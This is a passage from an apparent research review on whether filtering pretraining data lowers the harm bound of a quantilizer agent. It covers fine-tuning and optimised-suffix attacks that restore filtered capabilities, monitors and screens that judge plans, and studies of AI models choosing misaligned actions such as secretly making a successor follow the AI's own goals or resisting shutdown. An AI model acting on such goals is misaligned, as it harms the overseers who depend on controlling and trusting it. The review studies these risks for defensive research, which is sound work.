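The researchers varied the filters to remove between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. After either kind of filtering, their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) scored about as well as random guessing on two medical exams.

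The slowdown factors from this study, about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal, sound enormous partly because they compare amounts of computing power, and a model's loss changes slowly with computing power. For example, if a tenfold cut in computing power raised the loss by 10 per cent, a 7,000-fold cut would raise it by about 44 per cent.

*DETER*, by a different team, compared the two methods again at up to about 1 billion parameters. The table gives results for its largest models, each with 20 per cent of tokens removed. The middle columns show how much higher each model's loss on correct exam answers was than an unfiltered model's, so a larger number means less knowledge. The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

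| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering plus suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2,090,000 |

Token filtering had a much stronger effect on medicine than document filtering did, but it also hurt biology more. With both methods, the increase for medicine was about three times the increase for biology, so on this comparison token filtering looks stronger but not more selective. Undoing it took only about twice as much text as undoing document filtering, whereas in the earlier experiments with 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing token removal took almost nine times as much fine-tuning.

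The method in the last row of the table adds a step that regularly trains the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Compared with document filtering alone, this made the missing knowledge about twenty times harder to restore, and it damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering did. The step works against the model's ability to learn a subject indirectly after text about it has been deleted.

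### Mistakes in the labels

Every filter depends on labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested the effect of labeling errors by flipping some of its classifier's labels at random. Even a slightly higher error rate made the filter much less effective, though further errors mattered less and less. Lowering the filtering threshold could partly make up for a poor classifier, at least in larger models.

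Missing labels cause a similar problem. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus small amounts of specialised text, including virology and cybersecurity. In one test they labelled only half of the data, so the filter missed half of the specialised text. The filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model given 85 per cent of the training. Their own method, which stores what a model learns about each subject in a separate module that the developer can switch off, reduced that figure to 60 per cent.

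A filter that catches a given share of hazardous documents may remove a smaller share of the cost in the quantilizer bound. Documents repeat each other, so a model trained on only half of the documents on a subject may still learn most of what the full set contains.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Three studies measured how the effect of filtering changes with model size, and all found that it grows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* covers models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion, and Maiwald and colleagues tested models from 8 million to 3 billion.

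Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model improves on every subject mainly by learning general patterns of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned these patterns, so more of its further improvement on a subject comes from text about that subject. Filtering out that text therefore reduces the larger model's improvement more.

As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much.

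Maiwald and colleagues also varied how much data they removed. At 650 million parameters, widening the filter from 0.11 to 4.8 per cent of the training entries increased its effect on viral proteins by only about 60 per cent. The narrow filter therefore produced much of the wider filter's effect, although it mostly affected the virus families it removed.

The evidence on durability is less consistent. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger filtered models took more resources to restore, and Roland and colleagues found that they resisted a fixed amount of fine-tuning better. But in *DETER*, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell from 130,000 tokens for the smallest model to 100,000 for the largest.

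All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the trend could reverse in larger ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few in its prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. According to the same review, the durable protection that filtering gives for whole fields of science doesn't seem to extend to niche topics.

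### From knowledge to the base cost

A 33 per cent drop in quiz performance doesn't make the cost bound 33 per cent tighter. For a single type of harm, the base cost can be written as

C = a·w·L

where a is the probability that a draw from γ attempts the harmful plan, w is the probability that the attempt works, and L is the cost if it does. Removing knowledge mainly lowers w. A quiz gives some indirect evidence about w and none about a or L.

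How far w falls depends on how a plan uses the knowledge. Suppose a plan works only if the model knows all of n independent facts, and filtering cuts the chance of knowing each fact by a third. The chance that the plan works then falls by a third if n is 1, by 87 per cent if n is 5, and by 98 per cent if n is 10. The bound for this harm would tighten by a factor of nearly 60 if n is 10.

The bound can also tighten by less than a third. Suppose there are ten routes to the same result and knowing any one is enough. Given the shares of known answers estimated from the Anthropic experiment, filtering lowers the chance of knowing at least one route from 71 to 55 per cent, a reduction of only 22 per cent. A model that knows one fact about a subject also probably knows others, so the first calculation, which treats facts as independent, is too optimistic.

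A lack of equipment or laboratory skill may limit a plan more than a lack of facts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares evidence on several stages of biological risk and finds that AI models already help a great deal with information, but that their effect on a person's chance of completing all the practical steps is low and uncertain. If most attempts fail for these practical reasons, w was already small before filtering, and removing facts might not change it much.

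C also includes harms unrelated to the filtered subject. In the running example, C is 0.1 and the bound at q = 0.01 is 10. Suppose plans that need the filtered knowledge contribute 0.06 to C, and fraud, accidents and all other harms contribute 0.04. A filter that removed 90 per cent of the first contribution would reduce C to 0.046 and the bound to 4.6, and removing all of it would reduce the bound only to 4.

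Ignorance can also cause harm. The token-filtered models sometimes gave fluent but false answers to health questions. A laboratory assistant without knowledge of dangerous reactions might likewise recommend one by accident. The cost c includes accidental harm as well as intended harm. If such accidents raised the second part of the base cost from 0.04 to 0.06, the bound would rise from 4.6 to 6.6.

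Filtering could also remove useful actions, especially for tasks close to the filtered subject. The biology column in the *DETER* results suggests that an agent working on vaccines could lose many of these actions, but no study has measured how many of its best plans would remain.

Loss on the removed subject is somewhat closer to C than a quiz score is, because it comes directly from the probabilities in γ. If filtering raises the loss by 0.1 nats per token, the model gives a particular 100-token passage a probability about 22,000 times lower. But the model could express the same harmful plan in many ways, and part of the higher loss may only reflect unfamiliar vocabulary and style. That unfamiliarity could be one reason a small amount of fine-tuning removed the gap in *DETER*.

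The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a lower WMDP score doesn't establish that a model has completely or reliably lost a hazardous capability. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody has built a benchmark for protein models that connects performance to biological risk.

An experiment to measure C would sample plans from matched filtered and unfiltered models on the agent's intended tasks and have experts judge how harmful each plan is. Nobody could safely carry out the most dangerous plans to see whether they work, so the study would need a harmless substitute for that test.

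*No Safe Dose* comes closer to this design than the studies of hazardous knowledge because it counted unsafe outputs directly, and a quiz about unsafe images would not have measured their rate. To check whether mistakes by the filter explained the unsafe images that remained, the researchers rebuilt the supposedly safe training set under stricter and different definitions and trained new models, but unsafe outputs didn't disappear. When they used real images instead of synthetic ones, the rate of unsafe outputs was 23.1 per cent.

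### When the agent can look things up

A filter removes knowledge from a model's memory, but an agent with a search tool can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple form of this. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of research papers, then asked filtered and unfiltered models the questions with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Both kinds of model answered well when they had the abstract.

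The base distribution of an agent that can search includes everything it might do after reading what it finds. Suppose the agent uses the search tool before planning in a share p of draws from γ, and filtering removes all the harm from the other draws but none from these. If the two kinds of draws had the same average cost before filtering, the base cost falls from C to p·C.

In the running example, the bound would fall from 10 to 0.1 for an agent that searches in 1 per cent of draws, but only to 8 for one that searches in 80 per cent. A model that lacks knowledge may also search more often than one that has it. If filtering raised p to 95 per cent, the bound would be 9.5, and almost all of the benefit would be lost.

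This assumes that the search tool finds what the filter removed. Some dangerous information isn't online, and finding and combining scattered pieces is harder than reading an abstract that contains the answer. The model might also fail to understand specialised text without the background knowledge the filter removed. The open-book questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract, so they don't test this.

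O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a malicious person could use the same tool directly, so the model adds little to the risk of misuse. This argument is no reason to lower C, which counts the harm of the agent's own actions. An agent with an innocent goal might come across a dangerous method that happens to score well, even if no malicious person is involved.

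Quantilizing each step separately makes this worse, because the factors of 1/q multiply. If an agent with q = 0.1 first picks a search query and then picks a plan based on the results, a particular combination of query and plan can become 100 times as likely as under γ.

Other safeguards can cover some of what filtering misses. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking made the models much worse at using dangerous text in the prompt. But no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that filtering could also help with monitoring, because a model that has to work through unfamiliar material in writing gives a monitoring system more to read.

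A designer can also restrict the tool itself. O'Brien and colleagues propose letting only trusted users connect a model to a database of sensitive information. For a quantilizer, limiting searches to a vetted library would make hazardous retrieval rarer without retraining the model. The designer would still have to measure C with the library connected, because tests of the model alone don't cover what it might do with what it reads.

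## Whether a model needs harmful text to recognise and avoid harm

The language model that supplies a quantilizer's plans may also judge them, either by scoring each plan as the utility function or by screening out plans it classifies as harmful. A harm filter on the pretraining data can make harmful plans rarer, but it can also leave the model worse at spotting the ones that remain. In toxicity experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the models trained on the most heavily filtered data were the worst at identifying toxic text, which hints at this second effect.

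### When a model judges its own plans

The cost bound C/q holds for any utility function, so a model that scores plans badly can't raise the bound. It can only bring the actual cost closer to it. In the running example, C is 0.1 and the bound at q = 0.01 is 10. If the unfiltered model recognises every harmful plan and ranks it near the bottom, the actual expected cost is zero. If a filter cuts the base cost tenfold, the bound falls to 1. But if the filtered model mistakes the remaining harmful plans for excellent ones and ranks them all at the top, the actual cost rises from zero to 1.

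A screen can tighten the bound. Rejecting a sampled plan removes it from the base distribution, as the ideal filter does, so the earlier formula for C′ applies. If the screen misses a share μ of the total cost and rejects few harmless plans, the bound becomes about μC/q. The miss rates below are invented.

| Model | Base cost | Share of harm the screen misses | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no screen | 0.1 | all | 10 |
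| Unfiltered, screened | 0.1 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Filtered, no screen | 0.01 | all | 1 |
| Filtered, screened | 0.01 | 60% | 0.6 |

The screened unfiltered model has the lowest bound, although harm is ten times as common in its raw output. Filtering lowers the bound of a screened model only if it cuts the base cost by a larger factor than it raises the screen's miss rate. If filtering cuts the base cost tenfold, a screen that used to miss 5 per cent of harmful outputs can miss up to 50 per cent before the bound is higher than it was without filtering. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried on C4 cut toxic outputs by a factor of about 3.3. With a cut of that size, the miss rate could rise only to about 16 per cent.

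False alarms also raise the bound. If the filtered model's screen rejected half of all harmless plans, the last bound in the table would double to 1.2, and the designer would do better with no screen.

A higher miss rate doesn't prove that the model has become worse at recognising harm. Suppose crude plans account for 90 per cent of the cost and subtle ones for the rest, and the screen misses 1 per cent of the crude harm and 41 per cent of the subtle harm, or 5 per cent overall. A filter that removes all the crude plans cuts the base cost to a tenth but raises the screen's miss rate to 41 per cent, even if the model's judgement hasn't changed. The bound falls only from 0.5 to 0.41, because the screen was already catching nearly all the harm that the filter removed.

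### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* provides the most direct evidence that harmful text can be useful. The researchers combined a fixed amount of C4 with varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on each mixture. Because the amount of C4 didn't change, a shortage of ordinary text can't explain the results, although it might explain those of Longpre and colleagues.

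The idea came from a toy network that had to store twelve patterns in four dimensions, so the patterns had to share directions in the network's internal activity. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped most with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in a language model's training text, the model's representation of it might likewise overlap with unrelated ideas, which would make toxicity hard to detect or suppress without side effects.

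To check this in the language models, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. They trained one probe for each attention head (a small component that moves information between words) to separate toxic from harmless statements. Average probe accuracy was only 0.67 to 1.18 points higher in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean model. But the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and those heads matter most for the next experiment.

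The researchers then steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 chosen heads away from toxicity while the models were writing. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. The toxicity scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. One set of prompts is from Toxigen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and the other is from Gehman and colleagues. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

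| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Gehman prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

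Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic, but weak steering reversed the order with almost no increase in loss.

Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity further, but it also raised the model's loss by 0.61 (last column). The model therefore gave the correct next token only about 54 per cent of its former probability on a typical prediction, while the clean model kept about 76 per cent. A fairer comparison uses settings with similar loss, medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other prompts (14.3 against 13.3). A steered model is a new base distribution for a quantilizer, which would lose some of its best plans if steering damaged the model's general ability.

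More familiar kinds of post-training gave mixed results. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, the 4chan model scored 27.5 on Toxigen and the clean model 38.9. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3, so the toxic text made little difference. The researchers also attacked the steered models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. The attack succeeded on 38.5 per cent of requests to the 4chan model and 46 per cent of those to the clean one, a gap that could be chance with so few requests.

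These results do not settle whether to filter toxic data, although *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* presents them as a definitive answer. The experiment added abusive forum text from 4chan to C4, which was already fairly clean, and never removed anything from ordinary web text. A mixture with 10 per cent 4chan is far more toxic than the text most developers start from. Past 10 per cent, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The experiment does establish that a base model's toxicity can be a misleading guide to its toxicity after further work.

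### Harmful text with an explanation attached

A model can learn to recognise harm without being trained on raw abuse. Maini and colleagues had another language model rewrite harmful web pages while keeping much of their information. Their model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on everything. Lost ability is unlikely to explain this, since the two models had nearly identical averages on nine standard benchmarks.

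The researchers then replaced the missing text in three steps. Adding mildly harmful pages, rewritten to explain the risks, lowered compliance from 43.8 to 33.6 per cent. Adding conversations in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1 per cent, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0 per cent. Each step added text as well as changing its content, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from recognising harm and how much from practice at refusing.

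Straight after safety training, all of the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences appeared only after later fine-tuning on maths, which was unrelated to safety. A designer who measured C before that fine-tuning would have seen no reason to prefer one training corpus to another.

Another method in the same study closely resembles a quantilizer's screen. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random positions in harmful training passages, amounting to 5 per cent of each passage's length, so the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. When the finished model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several partial answers, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely. With all the other changes in place, this lowered compliance to about 8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when the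 marker was added only during later fine-tuning. A model trained only on safe text would have no examples from which to learn the marker during pretraining.

SafeBeam wouldn't suit a quantilizer. It searches for one likely answer instead of sampling, so the cap of 1/q on the density ratio no longer applies. It also discards half of the candidates at every step, even if none are harmful. A designer could instead sample complete plans as usual and reject those where the marker's probability exceeds a fixed threshold. This screen would work like the one in the table of bounds, and the designer could measure its miss rate.

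In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model should learn about harm from the start. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model trained from the start on a mixture that included the rewritten pages and refusals. Two others began with safe text only and switched to the mixture after 20 and 60 per cent of training. A fourth saw only safe text throughout.

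With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, and the models that switched after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. With SafeBeam, starting at 0 per cent gave the best results. Probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models that started earliest, especially when the training text included the warning markers.

The models whose internal activity best distinguished harm weren't the ones that avoided it best by default. Their advantage appeared when a procedure used that distinction. For a designer choosing between the two jobs described at the start of this section, early exposure to explained harm seems to produce a better judge, while starting that exposure somewhat later seems to produce a better source of plans.

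Sam and colleagues compared deleting harmful pages with deletion plus teaching. They had no model trained on raw web text, so a developer can't use their study to judge whether deleting harmful pages is worse than leaving them in. The models that switched later also saw less safety material in total, but that can't be the whole explanation, because more safety material didn't consistently make the models safer.

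### Knowledge and dispositions

Both groups that found benefits in harmful text suggest that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. But filtering out dangerous biology didn't backfire, which suggests that this isn't true of every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit the idea to dispositions, such as writing insults, trying to comply with a harmful request or following a set of principles. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents has little else to learn it from. On this hypothesis, filtering durably removes knowledge but not dispositions.

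They tested the second half on the same chat models from Maini and colleagues whose filtered versions were more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. They fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered versions on 3,900 such examples, then graded the models' answers to 250 new requests. The filtered versions were only slightly more resistant on average. Circuit breaking protected both kinds of model fairly well, but training them to answer harmful requests with incompetent help did not.

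This fits the hypothesis, but the contrast with biology is loose. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and the chat models 1.7 billion. The filters and attacks also differed, and one test was a quiz while the other graded willingness and success together. A better-controlled experiment would train four models on the same corpus, with a biology filter, a toxicity filter, both or neither, and test all four with the same attacks.

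The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) suggests that filtering may work better against complex harmful behaviours, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. These descriptions mostly agree with the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues on the cases that researchers have tried, but they differ from it on a single obscure fact about a pathogen. The hypothesis predicts that filtering should work on such a fact because it is precise knowledge, whereas the two reports' descriptions suggest that filtering would work less well because the fact is simple and narrow.

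In the earlier formula C = a·w·L, a is the probability that the model attempts something harmful and w is the probability that the attempt works. A filter could in principle lower w by removing knowledge but raise a by making the model more disposed to attempt harm. If it doubled a but cut w to a fifth of its previous value, C would still fall by 60 per cent. For fraud or harassment, where an attempt needs no special knowledge, w would barely change, so doubling a would nearly double C.

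### Refusing questions about a missing subject

If a model must understand a subject to avoid it, a model that knows nothing about the subject should be hard to train to refuse questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this with models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove medical text. The researchers fine-tuned chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer general requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

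Models trained with token removal, which hides medical tokens completely, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. Models trained with loss masking, which leaves those tokens visible, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Models trained with document filtering did worst, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions, so they had not learned which requests to refuse.

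This is good evidence against the broad claim that a model must train on text about a subject before it can learn to avoid that subject. It is less reassuring about the filters developers are most likely to use, which delete whole documents, as both weapons experiments in the previous section did.

The researchers have a plausible explanation for why medicine behaves differently from toxicity. To recognise medical text, a model without medical training only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words and is toxic because of how they combine, so the model can't recognise it the same way. Their probes support this explanation. The filtered models could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

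A filtered model used as a screen may be able to reject every plan on a removed subject but unable to sort the harmful ones from the harmless ones. This would not affect an agent that schedules deliveries, but if the agent designs vaccines, the screen would have to either reject its best work along with the dangerous plans or let both through. Any judge that treats unfamiliarity as a sign of harm might also reject good plans for being new, since high-scoring plans are often unusual, and pass a fraud written in everyday business language.

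### Text about misbehaving AI

Some of the harms that most worry quantilizer designers are tendencies of AI systems, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Training text contains a great deal about both, from film plots to research papers. *Alignment Pretraining* hypothesises that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems behaving badly will predict that an AI assistant behaves badly, and will act accordingly when it plays one.

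The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and asked them 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. Here, a misaligned action is one that puts the AI's own power or survival ahead of people's interests. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The filter removed most discussion of AI, and the researchers repeated other documents to keep the amount of training the same.

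Separately, they generated millions of documents in which AI systems face such situations and behave well. These positive examples made up about 1 per cent of training and covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no documents written for them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

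| Training text | Base, covered | Base, not covered | Post-trained, covered | Post-trained, not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered, positive examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Filtered, positive examples | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Filtering alone lowered misaligned choices by about 14 points on the covered questions and 18 on the others, and part of that reduction remained after post-training. This counts against the view that filtering can't change dispositions, although the experiment didn't include an attack designed to bring the misaligned behaviour back. Positive examples alone lowered misaligned choices much more than filtering alone did.

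The researchers call the extra benefit of filtering on top of positive examples marginal. That is true in percentage points, but a cost bound depends on ratios. Going from 9.2 to 4.2 per cent would more than halve a bound based on this behaviour, which might matter a good deal to a quantilizer's designer. But the benefit isn't reliable. After post-training it shrinks to about a fifth, and when the prompt had no instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, or anything similar, the filtered model did slightly worse (15.6 per cent against 13.2). When the researchers added the positive examples only in the last 1 per cent of base training, the filtered base model made misaligned choices 2.8 per cent of the time and the unfiltered one 0.9 per cent. Each mixture had only one training run, so some of these reversals may be noise.

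Random choice would score 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent is close to no preference. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so this bias moves its score towards 50. At the strength they found for most prompts, the bias would raise a score of 31 per cent to only about 35, and most of the gap would remain.

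The filter removed good and neutral accounts of AI along with the bad ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having no bad examples from that of having hardly any examples. On a personality test, the filtered base model gave more answers associated with manipulativeness and similar traits than the unfiltered one. The researchers think the filtered model had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave and answered closer to random. Their positive examples often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and turns it down, so these examples teach the model what the harm looks like as well as how to respond to it.

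The same study also added text about misaligned AI. When this text was present from the beginning, the base model made slightly more misaligned choices on the covered questions than the unfiltered model did (50.8 per cent). After post-training it made fewer (20.9 against 33.5 per cent), which resembles the 4chan result. But when the researchers added the bad examples late, the post-trained models were worse than the unfiltered one, at about 42 per cent. Early exposure may give post-training a clear pattern to correct, while late exposure may only teach the model to misbehave, though nobody has shown this directly.

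None of the pretraining mixtures prevented emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad advice starts to behave badly in general. All four main models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. A designer who fine-tunes a base model on flawed data therefore can't rely on the figures in the table.

These figures don't measure C either. As with the biology quiz, a model may pick an option that it would almost never produce unprompted. It may also write a plan that it wouldn't pick in a test that lists an honest alternative beside it.

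### Giving the judge's job to another model

A designer can avoid much of the conflict by using a filtered model to write the plans and an unfiltered one to judge them. If the unfiltered judge still missed only 5 per cent of the harm in the filtered model's plans, the bound in the running example would fall to 0.05, a tenth of the best figure in the table of bounds. The judge needs dangerous knowledge, but it only has to return a verdict, and the designer can keep its weights private.

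The toxicity experiments offer some support. Welbl and colleagues got their lowest toxicity rates by combining a model trained on filtered text with a separate classifier that checked its output, so the model itself didn't need to recognise insults.

The judge should probably not be the classifier that filtered the training text, because that classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of harm in plans that it missed in documents. In the extreme case, where the only harm left in γ is the kind it can't detect, the screen adds nothing. A second model that misses different kinds of harm would be more useful, even if it were less accurate overall.

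Subtle plans, discussed earlier in this section, are also a problem for a separate judge. If the filter has removed the crude harm, the harmful plans that remain are hard for even an excellent judge to detect. The judge's miss rate on the unfiltered model's plans would therefore underestimate its miss rate on the filtered model's plans.

### Measuring the plans and the judge together

The existing experiments suggest that filtering does some damage to recognition, but far less than a jump from missing 5 per cent of harm to missing 60. The average gap between probes was about one point, and even the strictest filter tested by Longpre and colleagues lowered identification scores by about 5 per cent. On those figures, a filter that cut the base cost tenfold would probably be worth having. But all of these experiments tested recognition of short toxic statements, and most involved extra training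 on labelled examples. None measured how well a filtered model recognises a harmful plan in its own output.

Answering this question would require extending the experiment proposed in the previous section, in which experts judge plans from matched filtered and unfiltered models. Each model would also judge its own plans and the other's. The designer could then calculate each model's base cost, the share of that cost each judge misses, and the share of harmless plans each judge rejects. The public models from O'Brien and colleagues would suit this experiment for biology, and those from *Alignment Pretraining* are also public.

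Counting the harmful plans that pass the screen would be the simplest method, but it would also take the most work. In the running example, one in 200,000 of the unfiltered model's plans is harmful and passes, compared with about one in 167,000 of the filtered model's. Telling those rates apart with any confidence would take more than 40 million plans from each model.

Measuring the miss rate separately takes much less work. The gap between 5 and 60 per cent is so wide that a few dozen harmful plans from each model would reveal it, and researchers could collect these with prompts that invite harm. But a plan written in response to such a prompt is probably more blatant than one that turns up by accident among a million ordinary plans, so a judge could catch nearly all of the first kind and still miss most of the second. To reduce that risk, the researchers could include harmful plans that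 also score highly on an innocent task, because a quantilizer is most likely to pick those.

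## What developers report about filtering in released models

A designer who wanted a capable base distribution would probably start from a model that a large company has released. Several companies say they filter these models' training data for harm, but they disclose much less about their filtering than academic researchers do.

### What the companies disclose

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from GPT-4o, an earlier model. The card's section on pretraining describes a dataset of "trillions of tokens" but doesn't give the share of data removed or the filter's error rate.

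Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, they compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that scores similarly on general tests but was trained without the same cut. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models knew. On biology, gpt-oss-120b did about as well as expected from its general ability, and the researchers concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

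This is weak evidence against filtering, because halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it. Roland and colleagues found that a filter that misses half of the text on a subject has only a small effect. The comparison also can't show what the weapons filter did if o4-mini's data went through the same filter. And halving the biology text might make a model raise the subject less often without reducing what it knows. That would lower a, the probability of attempting a harmful plan in C = a·w·L, but a test of knowledge wouldn't detect the change.

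Google's stated aim in filtering data for Gemma 3, another family of downloadable models, is closer to lowering the base cost. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of pretraining data, intended to make both the pretrained and the finished models less likely to produce harmful content. The description includes no figures.

The companies say even less about the filters in some newer and more capable models. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says only that it used several methods "including deduplication and classification". The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering, and the only stated purpose is to reduce personal information. Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, despite any filtering OpenAI did.

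According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety". To remove illegal content, OpenAI may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. But most text that could help someone make a weapon is legal, including ordinary virology papers.

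According to the summary, OpenAI also trained Astra partly on synthetic data from its own earlier models. If an earlier model had learned information that the filter removes from web pages, its synthetic text could reintroduce it unless OpenAI filtered that text too. Synthetic text also weakens the original reason for trusting γ, since a model trained on it partly imitates other models instead of people.

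### The closest thing to a matched comparison

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed data related to cybersecurity from the training corpus of Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the simulated tasks it used for reinforcement learning, while trying to keep general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

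The success rate therefore fell by about a tenth. Even if hacking caused all the harm in the running example, and the harm fell in proportion, the cost bound would fall only from 10 to about 9. An agent that can tell whether an exploit worked can try again if it didn't. If attempts were independent, the filtered model would succeed 96 per cent of the time with two tries, more often than the other version does with one. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model fails at some problems every time, so a second try would help less than this.

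The gap may also have little to do with pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. If both versions in the comparison started from the same K3 weights, the 9.5-point gap reflects only what Moonshot left out of later training.

A low score is even harder to interpret without any comparison. Kimi K3 did much worse than leading American models on cyber exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this to an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the allegation is true and explains the weakness, the low score is not evidence about filtering.

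### What an outsider would need to know

To estimate how a filter changed C, an outsider would want to know how much text it removed, how often it removed harmless text, how often it missed harmful text, and how a matched unfiltered model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues published all of this for their small models. Apart from Moonshot's comparison, the large developers' descriptions above include none of it.

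The matched model matters most, because a filtered model's base cost alone doesn't show whether filtering helped. Suppose an outsider somehow measured that cost as 0.0109. The filter in the running example would give this result, having cut the cost from 0.1 by deleting most of the harm and 8 per cent of the harmless actions. So would a useless filter that deleted 8 per cent of all actions, none of them harmful, from a model whose base cost was only 0.01. The first filter tightened the bound ninefold, while the second loosened it by 9 per cent. Knowing the share of documents removed wouldn't show which filter was used, because that share isn't m.

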